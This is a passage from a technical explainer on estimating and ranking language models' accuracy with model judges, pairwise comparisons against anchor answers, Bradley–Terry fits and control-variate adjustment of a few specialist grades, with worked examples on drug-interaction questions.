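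The row for the much weaker anchor shows the problem with obviously bad anchor answers, which lose to both right and wrong answers. A very strong anchor has the opposite problem, because its answers can beat both. An ideal judge would still give an R² of 23% with an anchor that was always right, because correct answers would win half the time and wrong answers would never win. But a real judge may prefer the anchor's answer when both are correct, because it is clearer or more thorough.

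One way to hedge is to use several anchors. Zhang and colleagues compare each answer with answers from three anchor models, ranging from the small Ministral 3B to Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the three models they evaluate are also anchors, so each of those two is also compared with itself, which probably adds little.

### How much a small pilot can show

A pilot of 50 grades gives only a rough estimate of R². If the true value is 23%, as in the worked example, about 95% of such pilots would give an estimate between 5% and 54%. With 100 grades the range is 9% to 44%, and with 200 it is 12% to 37%. These ranges come from the usual large-sample approximation for a correlation, so the one for 50 grades is approximate. A pilot of 50 is therefore enough to distinguish a useless judge from an excellent one, but not to determine whether the comparisons would save a tenth of the grading or a third.

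The uncertainty is worse when accuracy is high. If the target model is right 95% of the time, 100 graded answers will include about five wrong ones, and the estimated share of those that win their comparisons could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

Small pilots also make useless signals look informative. With 50 grades, a signal unrelated to correctness will show an R² of about 2% on average, and six such signals fitted together will show about 12%. Six is a realistic number, since Zhang and colleagues use six signals per answer, including the three comparisons, a judge's score and the model's stated confidence. Trying several judges and keeping the best inflates R² in a similar way, so the developer should check the chosen judge on fresh grades.

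Adjusting an estimate with a weak signal can make it worse when there are few grades. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted their estimates using only a judge's score, the mean squared error with 50 grades was 12% higher than from grades alone. It was 11% lower with 100 grades and 15% lower with 200. They were estimating how accuracy varies with features such as difficulty, which spreads the grades thinly. An estimate of overall accuracy should need fewer grades before the adjustment helps.

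A reasonable plan is to grade 50 answers, drop the comparisons if correct answers don't clearly win more often than wrong ones, and otherwise keep grading up to 200 before relying on R².

### Model judges on pairs with known answers

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built a test entirely from discriminative pairs. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. Since the same model wrote both responses, differences in style could give a judge little help. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as wrong.

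GPT-4o got 56.6% of the pairs right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.3%. The best model Tan and colleagues tested, o3-mini with high reasoning effort, got 80.9%, including all 42 coding pairs but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs. A judge that guessed separately for each order would get both orders right on only 25% of pairs, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh when they describe many strong models as only slightly better than random guessing. The 50% baseline applies to a judge that guesses once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders.

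Newer judges do much better. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on a held-out quarter of the pairs from 17 datasets. On JudgeBench, Kimi-K3 chose the correct answer 93.5% of the time, Qwen 3.6-27B 90.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 71.4%. A quarter of JudgeBench is probably fewer than 90 pairs, so the gap between Kimi and Qwen could be chance, but DeepSeek scored too far below them for chance to explain it. Newer models may also have seen some of the questions in training, because JudgeBench has been public since 2024.

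In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored a similar 91–93% on 400 pairs from RewardBench, which covers factuality and mathematics among other things. The same three judges averaged 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A judge's accuracy on a public benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on drug interactions.

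Correctness is also one of the things judges disagree about most. Cao and colleagues asked their judges to compare responses on 87 attributes. When two judges preferred different responses overall, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which was more harmful, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the more correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate. The judges also weighted correctness differently. For example, Gemma-4-31B's choices depended more on whether a response followed instructions than on whether it was correct.

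Labels can fix some of this. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the attributes and learned new weights for them from labelled pairs. This raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. In the three datasets where they varied the number of labels, most of the gain came from the first 128–256. An evaluator with that many grades could do the same, but would need additional grades to measure R² afterwards.

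### Comparing solutions the judge could not produce

Dong and colleagues assume that a model can compare solutions to problems it can't solve. JudgeBench also provides a check on this premise, because Tan and colleagues had four of the judges solve the problems themselves. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that judging ability closely tracks solving ability.

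The models' judging looks even worse when compared with a simple rule. Suppose a judge picked the right answer whenever it could solve the problem, and otherwise guessed independently for each order of the two answers. With GPT-4o's ability to solve problems, this judge would score 66% overall, nearly ten points more than GPT-4o did. Mathematics was the only category in which any of the four models beat the rule, and only two did. GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the pairs correctly, against 69% for the rule. In coding, every model solved problems more often than it judged pairs correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64.3% of the problems but judged only 26.2% of the pairs correctly.

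These were 2024 models, and the pairs were deliberately difficult. Remeli and Hardt's results with weak judges are more encouraging, but they concern rankings rather than single answers.

Yoon, Bulovic and Miller (2025), in *Using tournaments to calculate AUROC for zero-shot classification with LLMs*, tried a related design, having the model compare different cases. One task was to decide whether a study's abstract supports a scientific claim. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, was right 49% of the time when it classified each case separately. When it compared pairs of cases and the researchers turned the results into ratings, accuracy rose to 82%. But the researchers used the correct labels to choose the cutoff between "supported" and "unsupported". Their figures also imply that about 26% of the claims were supported, so answering "unsupported" every time would have scored 74%.

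The ratings ranked a supported claim above an unsupported one 85% of the time. The small model could order the cases sensibly but was bad at choosing the cutoff between supported and unsupported claims, which a few grades can set.

### Human judges

People's preferences can also be a weak guide to correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of 900 responses from 1 to 5, and another group marked specific errors in them. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and writing how-to guides. Refusing to answer lowered the overall rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

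The crowdworkers also missed more factual errors when a response sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues prompted models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses. When models answered cautiously, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary responses, though the researchers found fewer. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, although this may be because better responses sound more confident.

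Asking specifically about facts did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, crowdworkers were shown some responses that answered a different prompt. They marked these as less factual, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Apparently, a bad impression of a response lowered their judgment of its accuracy.

The crowdworkers rated responses instead of choosing between them, and they had no special expertise. A pharmacist comparing two answers about drug interactions may do much better. The developer can test this by having specialists compare some of the pilot pairs, as long as the people who compare a pair don't also grade it.

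Preferences are also a bad basis for choosing a model judge. The judges that Cao and colleagues tested on JudgeBench matched the labels in Arena-Expert, a preference dataset, only 59–66% of the time. Cao and colleagues also asked seven people to rate 21 pairs of responses, selected from those on which models had disagreed. The raters agreed 92.8% of the time about individual attributes but only 57.6% of the time about which response was better overall. Much of the disagreement seems to come from how people weigh qualities against each other, which is another reason to ask which answer is more likely correct.

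### When to expect a weak signal

*The judge can't do the task.* The JudgeBench results suggest that how well a judge answers questions is a good first guide to how well it judges answers, so the developer should have the judge answer the pilot questions and check its answers against the specialists' verdicts. According to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, a judge that is no more accurate than the target model can't cut the number of grades needed by more than half, whatever method the evaluator uses to correct the judge's verdicts.

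*Few pairs are discriminative.* If the target and anchor models are both right on 90% of questions and their mistakes are independent, only 18% of pairs are discriminative, and even an ideal judge that has to pick a winner gives an R² of 9%. If the models instead tend to fail on the same questions, with both wrong on 8% and each wrong alone on another 2%, only 4% of pairs are discriminative and R² falls to 0.4%. Allowing ties would raise R² to 50% in the first case and 11% in the second, so a judge that can recognise ties helps a lot when the models are accurate.

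A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the target model is likely to prefer that answer to a correct one. In the pilot table, wrong answers win 30% of the time. If the judge shared a third of the target model's mistakes and always chose the target's answer in those cases, wrong answers would win 53% of the time and R² would fall from 23% to 7%.

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random wrong choices would have matched a third of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies.

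Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as the answer key for marking the others. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underestimated that of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of model and judge against true answers, so a pilot with one target model doesn't show that the same judge will be accurate for another.

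Models can be especially unreliable when they judge their own answers. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that model's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%. The new pairs were only slightly harder for GPT-4o, which scored 53.9% on them and 56.6% on the original pairs it had written itself.

Adding more judges helps less than expected. The three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on RewardBench made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The researchers calculated that the three provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. A majority vote was right on 93.3% of pairs, compared with an average of 92% for the individual judges. On the safety dataset, the vote was less accurate than the average judge, at 68% compared with 71%. Frontier and small open-weight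 judges shared few errors with each other, but a mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5% on RewardBench, slightly below the three frontier judges.

To check whether the judge shares the target model's mistakes, the developer can take the pilot questions where a wrong answer beat a correct anchor answer and have the judge answer them from scratch. If the judge keeps giving the target model's wrong answer, rewording the comparison prompt is unlikely to help, but a reference database or a judge that makes different mistakes might.

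## Ranking models by accuracy from comparisons alone

Suppose the developer has several candidate models for the drug-interaction questions and only needs to know which is the most accurate. The developer can find this out from comparisons, without any grades, as long as the judge's errors don't favour some models over others.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into a ranking is to fit the Bradley–Terry model. If competitors i and j have strengths uᵢ and uⱼ, then

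P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(uⱼ − uᵢ)).

Equal strengths give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Fitting the strengths means finding the values that make the observed results most probable. This is a logistic regression with one column per model. Each comparison is a row with +1 in the column of the model that wrote the first answer, −1 in that of the model that wrote the second, and 0 elsewhere. At the best fit, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number.

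Suppose models A, B and C are compared in pairs, 100 times per pair. A beats B 57 times, B beats C 57 times and A beats C 64 times. The fitted strengths are 0.29, 0 and −0.29. They predict 57.1 wins for A over B and 63.9 over C, which add up to A's actual total of 121. Leaderboards often multiply the strengths by 174 and add 1,000, which would give A a score of about 1,050.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains two ways the fit can fail. If two groups of models are never compared with each other, the data can't show how their scores relate. If one model wins every comparison, its estimated strength grows without limit, because a higher value always fits better. A small penalty on large strengths solves the second problem. In the first case, the penalty produces scores for all the models, but the data still can't show how the two groups compare,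 so it is worth checking that comparisons connect all the models before fitting.

Plain win rates often rank models almost as well as Bradley–Terry scores. The two give the same ranking when every pair of models is compared equally often. Bradley–Terry scores become useful when some pairs are compared more often than others, because a model that has mostly faced weak opponents has an inflated win rate. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.98 between win rates and Bradley–Terry scores on a dataset with balanced match-ups. The correlation was 0.91 on data from Chatbot Arena, where some models had about 30 times as many comparisons as others.

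Elo ratings are a worse choice than win rates or Bradley–Terry for a fixed set of answers. They change after each comparison, so the final ratings depend on the order of the comparisons. In Remeli and Hardt's experiments, Elo put 14% of model pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 11% for win rates and 10% for Bradley–Terry.

Ties can again count as half a win for each model. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes Davidson's extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which adds a parameter for how often ties occur. The developer can get margins of error by resampling whole questions and refitting the scores each time. Resampling individual comparisons would understate the uncertainty, because many comparisons share the same answers.

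### Why win rates can follow accuracy

Nothing in the Bradley–Terry model refers to correctness. To see when its ranking will match accuracy, take two models, A and B, with accuracies a and b. Let x be the share of questions that only A gets right and y the share that only B gets right. These are the discriminative pairs. Let T be the share of all other pairs, where both answers are right or both are wrong, so that x + y + T = 1. Questions that both models get right add equally to a and b, so

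a − b = x − y.

Now let q be the probability that the correct answer wins a discriminative pair, and s the probability that A wins any other pair. A's win rate W is

W = qx + (1 − q)y + sT.

Subtracting ½, written as (x + y + T)/2, gives

W − ½ = (q − ½)(a − b) + (s − ½)T.

The term with a − b is the effect of accuracy, and it favours the more accurate model whenever the judge beats chance on discriminative pairs. The term with T is the effect of everything else, such as a preference for A's style. If the judge has no such preference (s = ½), the more accurate model wins more than half the time, even if q is only 55%.

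Suppose A is right 70% of the time and B 60%, the judge picks the correct answer in 85% of discriminative pairs, and 58% of pairs are not discriminative, roughly the share in Remeli and Hardt's data. If the judge favors neither model on the non-discriminative pairs (s = ½), A wins 53.5% of all comparisons. The difference in accuracy puts A only 3.5 points above 50%, so a mild preference for B on the non-discriminative pairs can reverse the ranking. This happens when s falls below 0.5 − 0.035/0.58, or about 0.44. At s = 0.40, A wins 47.7% of comparisons, and collecting more of them would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

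The derivation also assumes that q is the same for both models. That assumption fails if a judge finds one model's mistakes more convincing than the other's. In the example, where x is 26% and y is 16%, this can reverse the ranking even with s = ½. If B's correct answers beat A's wrong ones 90% of the time, the ranking reverses when A's correct answers beat B's wrong ones less than about 75% of the time.

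If both assumptions hold for every pair of models, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A can appear only by chance. A cycle that persists with more data is a sign that the judgments depend on something other than correctness. Bradley–Terry strengths can't reproduce a cycle, so the developer should look at the raw win rates between pairs as well as the scores.

Small margins also require a lot of data. To be about 97.5% sure of ranking A and B in the right order, the developer would need around 780 comparisons. Alternatively, they could have both models' answers graded on about 160 questions. If two models were one point apart and everything else were the same, the developer would need about 78,000 comparisons.

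### Why the accuracy levels remain unknown

The win rate depends on the gap between the two accuracies, multiplied by a number that the developer doesn't know. Many combinations therefore produce the same result. All of these assume s = ½:

| A's accuracy | B's accuracy | Correct answer wins discriminative pairs (q) | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 85% | 53.5% |
| 95% | 85% | 85% | 53.5% |
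| 30% | 20% | 85% | 53.5% |
| 70% | 50% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| 67% | 60% | 100% | 53.5% |

Adding more models doesn't help determine their accuracies. With q at 85%, the three models in the Bradley–Terry example could have accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%, or equally 60%, 40% and 20%. If every model meets every other equally often and the assumptions hold, win rates rise linearly with accuracy, but we can't determine the line's slope or height from comparisons alone.

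Very lopsided results do put some limits on accuracy. Since q can't exceed 1, the gap between two models' accuracies must be at least twice the distance between the win rate and 50%. A model that wins 80% of its comparisons with another must be at least 60 points more accurate, so its own accuracy is at least 60%. These limits hold only if the judge has no other reason to prefer the winning model.

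### Rankings tested against answer keys

Remeli and Hardt checked how closely such rankings match accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers: SimpleQA, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics) and BBH (reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that the models had to write out answers. The judge then compared two answers without the answer key and chose the one it considered more likely to be correct.

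They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark, using between about 5,000 and 115,000 comparisons. As a baseline, they had the same judge mark each answer right or wrong on its own, again without the key. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the share of model pairs in the wrong order was:

| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Comparing answers | Marking each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 492 | 12 | 6% | 5% |
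| GPQA Diamond | 126 | 10 | 9% | 7% |
| GSM8K | 1,318 | 27 | 7% | 5% |
| BBH | 4,583 | 13 | 8% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 500 | 11 | 20% | 38% |

The shares come from Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 when every pair is in the right order and 0 when half of them are. The figures for marking are converted from the published values of τ.

The first four rows are good evidence that comparisons can rank models by accuracy. But they give little reason to choose comparisons over direct marking, which did slightly better on all four benchmarks and needed only a fifth to a half as many judgments. Comparisons have the better average over all five benchmarks only because of SimpleQA.

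The abstract reports a Spearman correlation, another measure of rank agreement, above 0.9. That can't be true of gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, because with 11 models and 20% of pairs in the wrong order, the highest possible Spearman correlation is about 0.87. The figure above 0.9 describes the benchmarks where the judge was fairly capable, but evaluators are most likely to lack an answer key for hard questions.

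### Weak judges

SimpleQA is the best test of weak judges because four of the five that Remeli and Hardt tried answered fewer than 10% of its questions correctly. These are the shares of model pairs that each judge put in the wrong order:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Comparing answers | Marking each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
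| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

For three of the four weak judges, comparing answers produced a better ranking than marking them directly, but only the two gpt-oss models produced a usable ranking from comparisons. Phi-4's ranking from comparisons was not much better than a random one, and it was better than the ranking from direct marking only because direct marking did so badly.

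Part of phi-4's failure came from how it handled refusals. SimpleQA lets a model decline to answer, and the accuracy ranking counted only the questions each model attempted. When phi-4 graded answers one at a time, it labelled 76.7% of the refusals as incorrect, which lowered the rank of cautious models such as Claude. The comparisons avoided this problem because Remeli and Hardt removed every pair in which a model declined. A fairer test would have removed the refusals from both methods.

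The exception, gemma-3-27b-it, was a very lenient judge that accepted 91.3% of attempted answers. Yet it rejected 7.6–21.6% of answers from the three least accurate models and only 1.2–2.2% from the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt say that its errors happened to line up with the true ranking, but this may involve less luck than they suggest. If a judge misses most mistakes but still rejects weak models' answers more often, its verdicts are useful for ranking the models, even if its accuracy estimates are far too high.

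An evaluator without an answer key can't tell which row of the table a new judge belongs in. Running both methods takes little extra effort, and a large disagreement between them is a good reason to grade some answers before trusting either ranking.

### Pairs where both answers are right or both are wrong

Non-discriminative pairs helped Remeli and Hardt rank models, although they could easily have made the rankings wrong. With these pairs alone, the judge misordered only 16% of model pairs on average, compared with 10% using all the comparisons. The more accurate model tended to win even when both answers were right or both were wrong, so s was usually on the correct side of ½.

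Discriminative pairs were still more informative where there were enough of them. Keeping only those pairs cut the share of misordered models from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BBH. An evaluator can't identify these pairs without grades, but allowing ties should have a similar effect if the judge uses them well.

The other pairs helped partly because weaker models often failed to stop after their final answer. They repeated a phrase or went on to write new questions and answers. Remeli and Hardt call this "echo" and found it in 65% of all BBH answers, with rates from zero for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B.

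To test whether repetition itself affected the verdicts, they took 500 pairs of BBH answers that contained no repetition. They made two altered versions of each pair, adding the question and answer three more times to answer A in one version and to answer B in the other. The judge, o3, chose answer A in 65% of the original pairs, 29% of the pairs where A had the repeated text, and 81% of the pairs where B had it. The difference between the two altered versions was 52 points overall but only 7 points among the 108 discriminative pairs. With so few discriminative pairs, the true effect among them could be as large as 21 points.

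Repetition improved these rankings only because inaccurate models repeated themselves more. If the most accurate model in a set did the same, an effect of this size could easily push s below 0.44 and reverse the order in the earlier example. A developer should remove any text after the final answer before running comparisons. The rankings in a test like this one may then look worse, but they will depend more on correctness.

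Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, show that non-discriminative pairs can distort a ranking even when no fallible judge is involved. They compared nine classifiers that detect toxic comments by checking whose numerical output was closer to the correct label, so when two classifiers were both right, the more confident one won. The rank correlation between Bradley–Terry scores and accuracy was −0.23. Rounding the outputs to 0 or 1 turned 88% of comparisons into ties and raised the correlation to 0.93. But on a dataset with five sentiment categories, rounding lowered the correlation from 0.90 to 0.69. All of these correlations are imprecise because each is based on only eight or nine classifiers.

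### Correcting for style and length

The standard correction for style adds terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds that i beats j = uᵢ − uⱼ + w₁ × (difference in length) + w₂ × (difference in formatting) + …

The strengths then describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this correction for Chatbot Arena, using answer length and counts of headers, bold text and lists. Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, and none of the others exceeded 0.031. The correction moved GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th place and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

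*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) tested a similar correction by comparing GPT-4 Turbo with a copy of itself that was asked to be either concise or detailed. The copy's win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed, and the correction narrowed this range to 41.9–51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, but Chatbot Arena measures what people prefer, so this doesn't show that the corrected ranking is closer to a ranking by accuracy.

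The best evidence suggests that correcting a preference ranking for style may not make it a better guide to accuracy. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people compare anonymous models. Among the 32 models with scores on GPQA Diamond, the raw ranking correlated with those scores at 0.753. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.741, and also correcting for length and vocabulary lowered it to 0.664. The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven capability benchmarks they checked, though each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

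Correcting for style can do harm because style and accuracy are related. If correct answers tend to be longer, perhaps because they show more working, the length term absorbs some of the advantage of being correct. In the equation above, the correction is meant to bring s closer to ½, but it also shrinks the effect of a − b. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings. If two models change places between the rankings, their order depends on style, and only grades can show which order is right.

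Correcting for style made little difference in Remeli and Hardt's study, apart from a slight improvement on MMLU-Pro. Style probably has less influence when a judge is asked about correctness on questions with definite answers than in a general preference vote.

### Self-preference

A judge that favours its own answers, or those of related models, breaks both assumptions in the derivation, because it raises s for the favoured model and makes q depend on which model wrote the correct answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports self-preference in every judge it tested on medical questions, though the size varied. Self-preference doesn't always change the ranking, and the risk is greatest when the models are closely matched. One Qwen judge inflated its own scores more than almost any other judge, but its answers were so much worse than the others that they still won only 30.2% of the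 time.

Much apparent self-preference may be ordinary error. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) measured how often a judge chose its own answer when that answer was the worse one, then swapped in an equally bad answer from another model and measured again. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35.3% of the time, only 6.5 percentage points more often than it chose another model's. Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answers less often than other models'. About half of the earlier findings the paper re-examined were no longer statistically significant after this check.

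A judge that mistakes wrong answers for correct ones equally often for every model has a low q, so it needs more comparisons, but it doesn't favour any model. If it makes this error mainly with its own answers, it can rank the models in the wrong order however many comparisons it makes. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that judges were especially prone to prefer their own wrong answers on questions they were bad at, and that reasoning at length before the verdict made this less common. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning helps after controlling for ordinary error.

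Remeli and Hardt tried to correct for self-preference by adding a term for answers from the judge's own model family, and the rankings hardly changed. This is weak evidence that self-preference has little effect on the rankings. With a single judge, whether a model belongs to the judge's family is a fixed property of that model, and Fang and colleagues point out that a regression can't separate a fixed property from the models' strengths without an extra constraint. If an OpenAI model wins often with an OpenAI judge, the model may be accurate or the judge may favour it, and the data fit both explanations equally well.

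Using judges from several families solves this, because the same model is then related to some judges and not to others. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) estimates the reliability of each judge in a panel of about 20, along with the models' strengths. Without grades, however, judges that share a bias with most of the panel can receive high reliability estimates. For a small study, choosing a judge unrelated to any of the ranked models is simpler.

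### How far the results extend

Remeli and Hardt made the ranking task easier by removing models whose accuracies were within one point of each other, which eliminated 22% of models on average. To check the effect, they restored the removed models on GSM8K, the benchmark that had lost the most. This raised the number of models from 27 to 41, but the share of pairs in the wrong order rose only from about 7% to 9%.

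That check supports the overall ranking but not the order of close pairs. Most pairs among 41 models are far apart in accuracy, so a method could order every close pair by coin toss and still get a high correlation. Developers often choose between two or three strong models with similar accuracy, which is a much harder task. For that choice, the relevant figure is the margin of error for the pair, not the correlation for the whole leaderboard.

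Evidence from open-ended questions is less encouraging. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared rankings of eight leading models. Arena-Hard, which uses a model judge to compare answers to open-ended prompts, had correlations of only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two benchmarks with answer keys. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. Some of the disagreement must come from the narrow range of models and the different questions, whereas the comparisons and accuracy scores in Remeli and Hardt's study covered the same questions.

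Feuer and colleagues also edited one model's answers to see what the judge would penalise. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the answers sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The judge gave an overall preference, with correctness as one of five criteria, so prompting it to judge only correctness should work better. Even so, a ranking of essays or medical advice may not follow accuracy as closely as a ranking on school mathematics.

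None of the models in Remeli and Hardt's study had been trained to win the judge's comparisons, so the results may not hold for a developer who uses the same judge to train a model and then to rank it.

The easiest way to avoid picking the best of several bad models is to have a specialist grade a few of the winner's answers, chosen at random. If the specialist grades 20 and finds none correct, the winner's accuracy is almost certainly below 15%, whatever its Bradley–Terry score.

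## Estimating accuracy from a few grades and many comparisons

Suppose the developer has a new pool of 1,000 drug-interaction answers from the target model. A model judge compares each answer with an anchor answer, and specialists grade 100 of them, chosen at random, and mark 74 correct. The target model wins 71% of its comparisons in the graded subset but 65% in the whole pool, so the graded questions probably suit it better than most, and 74% is probably too high. The developer can use the comparisons to estimate how much to subtract.

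### The adjusted estimate

Let y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let x be 1 if the answer won its comparison and 0 if it lost. The adjusted estimate is

The accuracy estimate is (mean of y in the graded subset) − β × (mean of x in the graded subset − mean of x in the whole pool).

The coefficient β converts a surplus of wins into a surplus of correct answers. In the earlier pilot table, 86% of winning answers were correct and 40% of losing ones, so swapping a loss for a win adds 0.46 correct answers on average. With β = 0.46, the estimate is

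0.74 − 0.46 × (0.71 − 0.65) = 0.712.

The graded subset had six more wins than a typical hundred questions would. Those extra wins account for about 2.8 of its correct answers, so the adjustment subtracts that amount from the number correct.

### Why a biased judge does not bias the estimate

Every question in the fixed pool has the same chance of being selected for grading, so over repeated draws of the graded subset, the subset's win rate averages to the pool's win rate, and the correction averages to zero for any value of β. The subset's share of correct answers averages to the accuracy on the whole pool, so the adjusted estimate does too. Since the pool is a random sample of the questions the developer cares about, the estimate is also unbiased for accuracy in that wider population.

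This proof doesn't depend on how good the judge is, because a judge's bias affects both win rates equally. A judge that preferred wrong answers would still be useful. If correct answers won 30% of the time and wrong ones 80%, β would be negative and R² would be 21%, almost as high as the 23% in the pilot table. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the same result for any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement.

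The proof requires that the graded subset is chosen at random, that graded and ungraded questions go through the same comparison procedure, and that β doesn't depend on the grades in the subset. A β taken from an earlier pilot meets the last condition.

### The best coefficient and the gain

The choice of β affects only the variance. To find the best value, we can rewrite the estimate as the mean of y − βx in the graded subset, plus β times the pool's win rate. Here n is the number of grades, M is the size of the pool, and π = n/M is the graded fraction. As before, a is the accuracy and w is the win rate.

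Chance enters in two places. The pool may be slightly easier or harder than the population, which contributes a variance of a(1 − a)/M. The specialists may also happen to grade an unusual part of the pool, which contributes (1 − π)/n times the variance of y − βx. That variance is

a(1 − a) − 2β Cov(x, y) + β² w(1 − w).

It is smallest when

β = Cov(x, y) / [w(1 − w)] = 0.105 / 0.2275 = 0.46.

At that value, the variance of y − βx is a(1 − a)(1 − R²). Adding the two contributions gives

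variance of the estimate = [a(1 − a)/n] × [1 − (1 − π)R²].

Grades alone have a variance of a(1 − a)/n, so the relative efficiency is

1 / [1 − (1 − π)R²] = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.23) = 1.26.

The 100 grades and 1,000 comparisons together therefore give an estimate as precise as 126 grades alone would. The standard error falls from 4.6 percentage points to 4.1, and the 95% interval narrows from about 9 points either side of the estimate to about 8. The gain is modest, but 26 extra grades from specialists could easily cost more than 1,000 calls to a model. If the judge could declare ties and R² rose to 47%, as in the earlier example, the comparisons would be worth about 73 extra grades.

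The coefficient β doesn't have to be exact. With β = 0.3 the relative efficiency would still be 1.22, and any β between 0 and 0.92 gives a more efficient estimate than the grades alone.

The developer could also treat the win rate of 65% as the accuracy. This estimate has a standard error of only 1.5 points, but it is five points too low if the true accuracy is 70%. Its mean squared error is then 27 squared percentage points, compared with 21 for the grades alone and 17 for the adjusted estimate. A different anchor could make the bias much larger.

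### The pool or the population

The gain also depends on whether the developer wants to know the accuracy on these 1,000 questions or on all questions of this kind. For these 1,000 questions, the first source of variance disappears, and the relative efficiency is 1/(1 − R²), or 1.30 in the example. For all questions of this kind, the relative efficiency can't exceed 1/π, because even perfect comparisons can't give a more precise estimate than grading all 1,000 answers.

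| R² | Population, 5% graded | Population, 10% graded | Population, 40% graded | Pool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| 23% | 1.28 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 1.90 | 1.82 | 1.43 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 4.17 | 3.57 | 1.92 | 5.00 |
| 100% | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | no limit |

The distinction between pool and population hardly matters when the signal is weak. But if the signal is strong and a large fraction of the answers is graded, the gain for the pool can be more than twice the gain for the population, so a published gain means little unless the reader knows which target it refers to.

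### Estimating the coefficient from the same grades

Most evaluators have no earlier pilot and must estimate β from the grades they are adjusting. Suppose 62 of the 71 winning answers (87.3%) and 12 of the 29 losing answers (41.4%) in the graded subset are correct. The estimate of β is the difference between these shares, which is again 0.46.

With a yes/no signal, there is a simpler way to get the same number. The developer can take the accuracy of winning answers and of losing answers from the graded subset, and weight them by how common wins and losses are in the whole pool:

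0.65 × 87.3% + 0.35 × 41.4% = 71.2%.

This version shows that reusing the grades need not cause bias. The graded winning answers are a random sample of all the winning answers in the pool, so their accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of the whole group. The same is true of the losing answers. The graded subset only needs to contain some of each.

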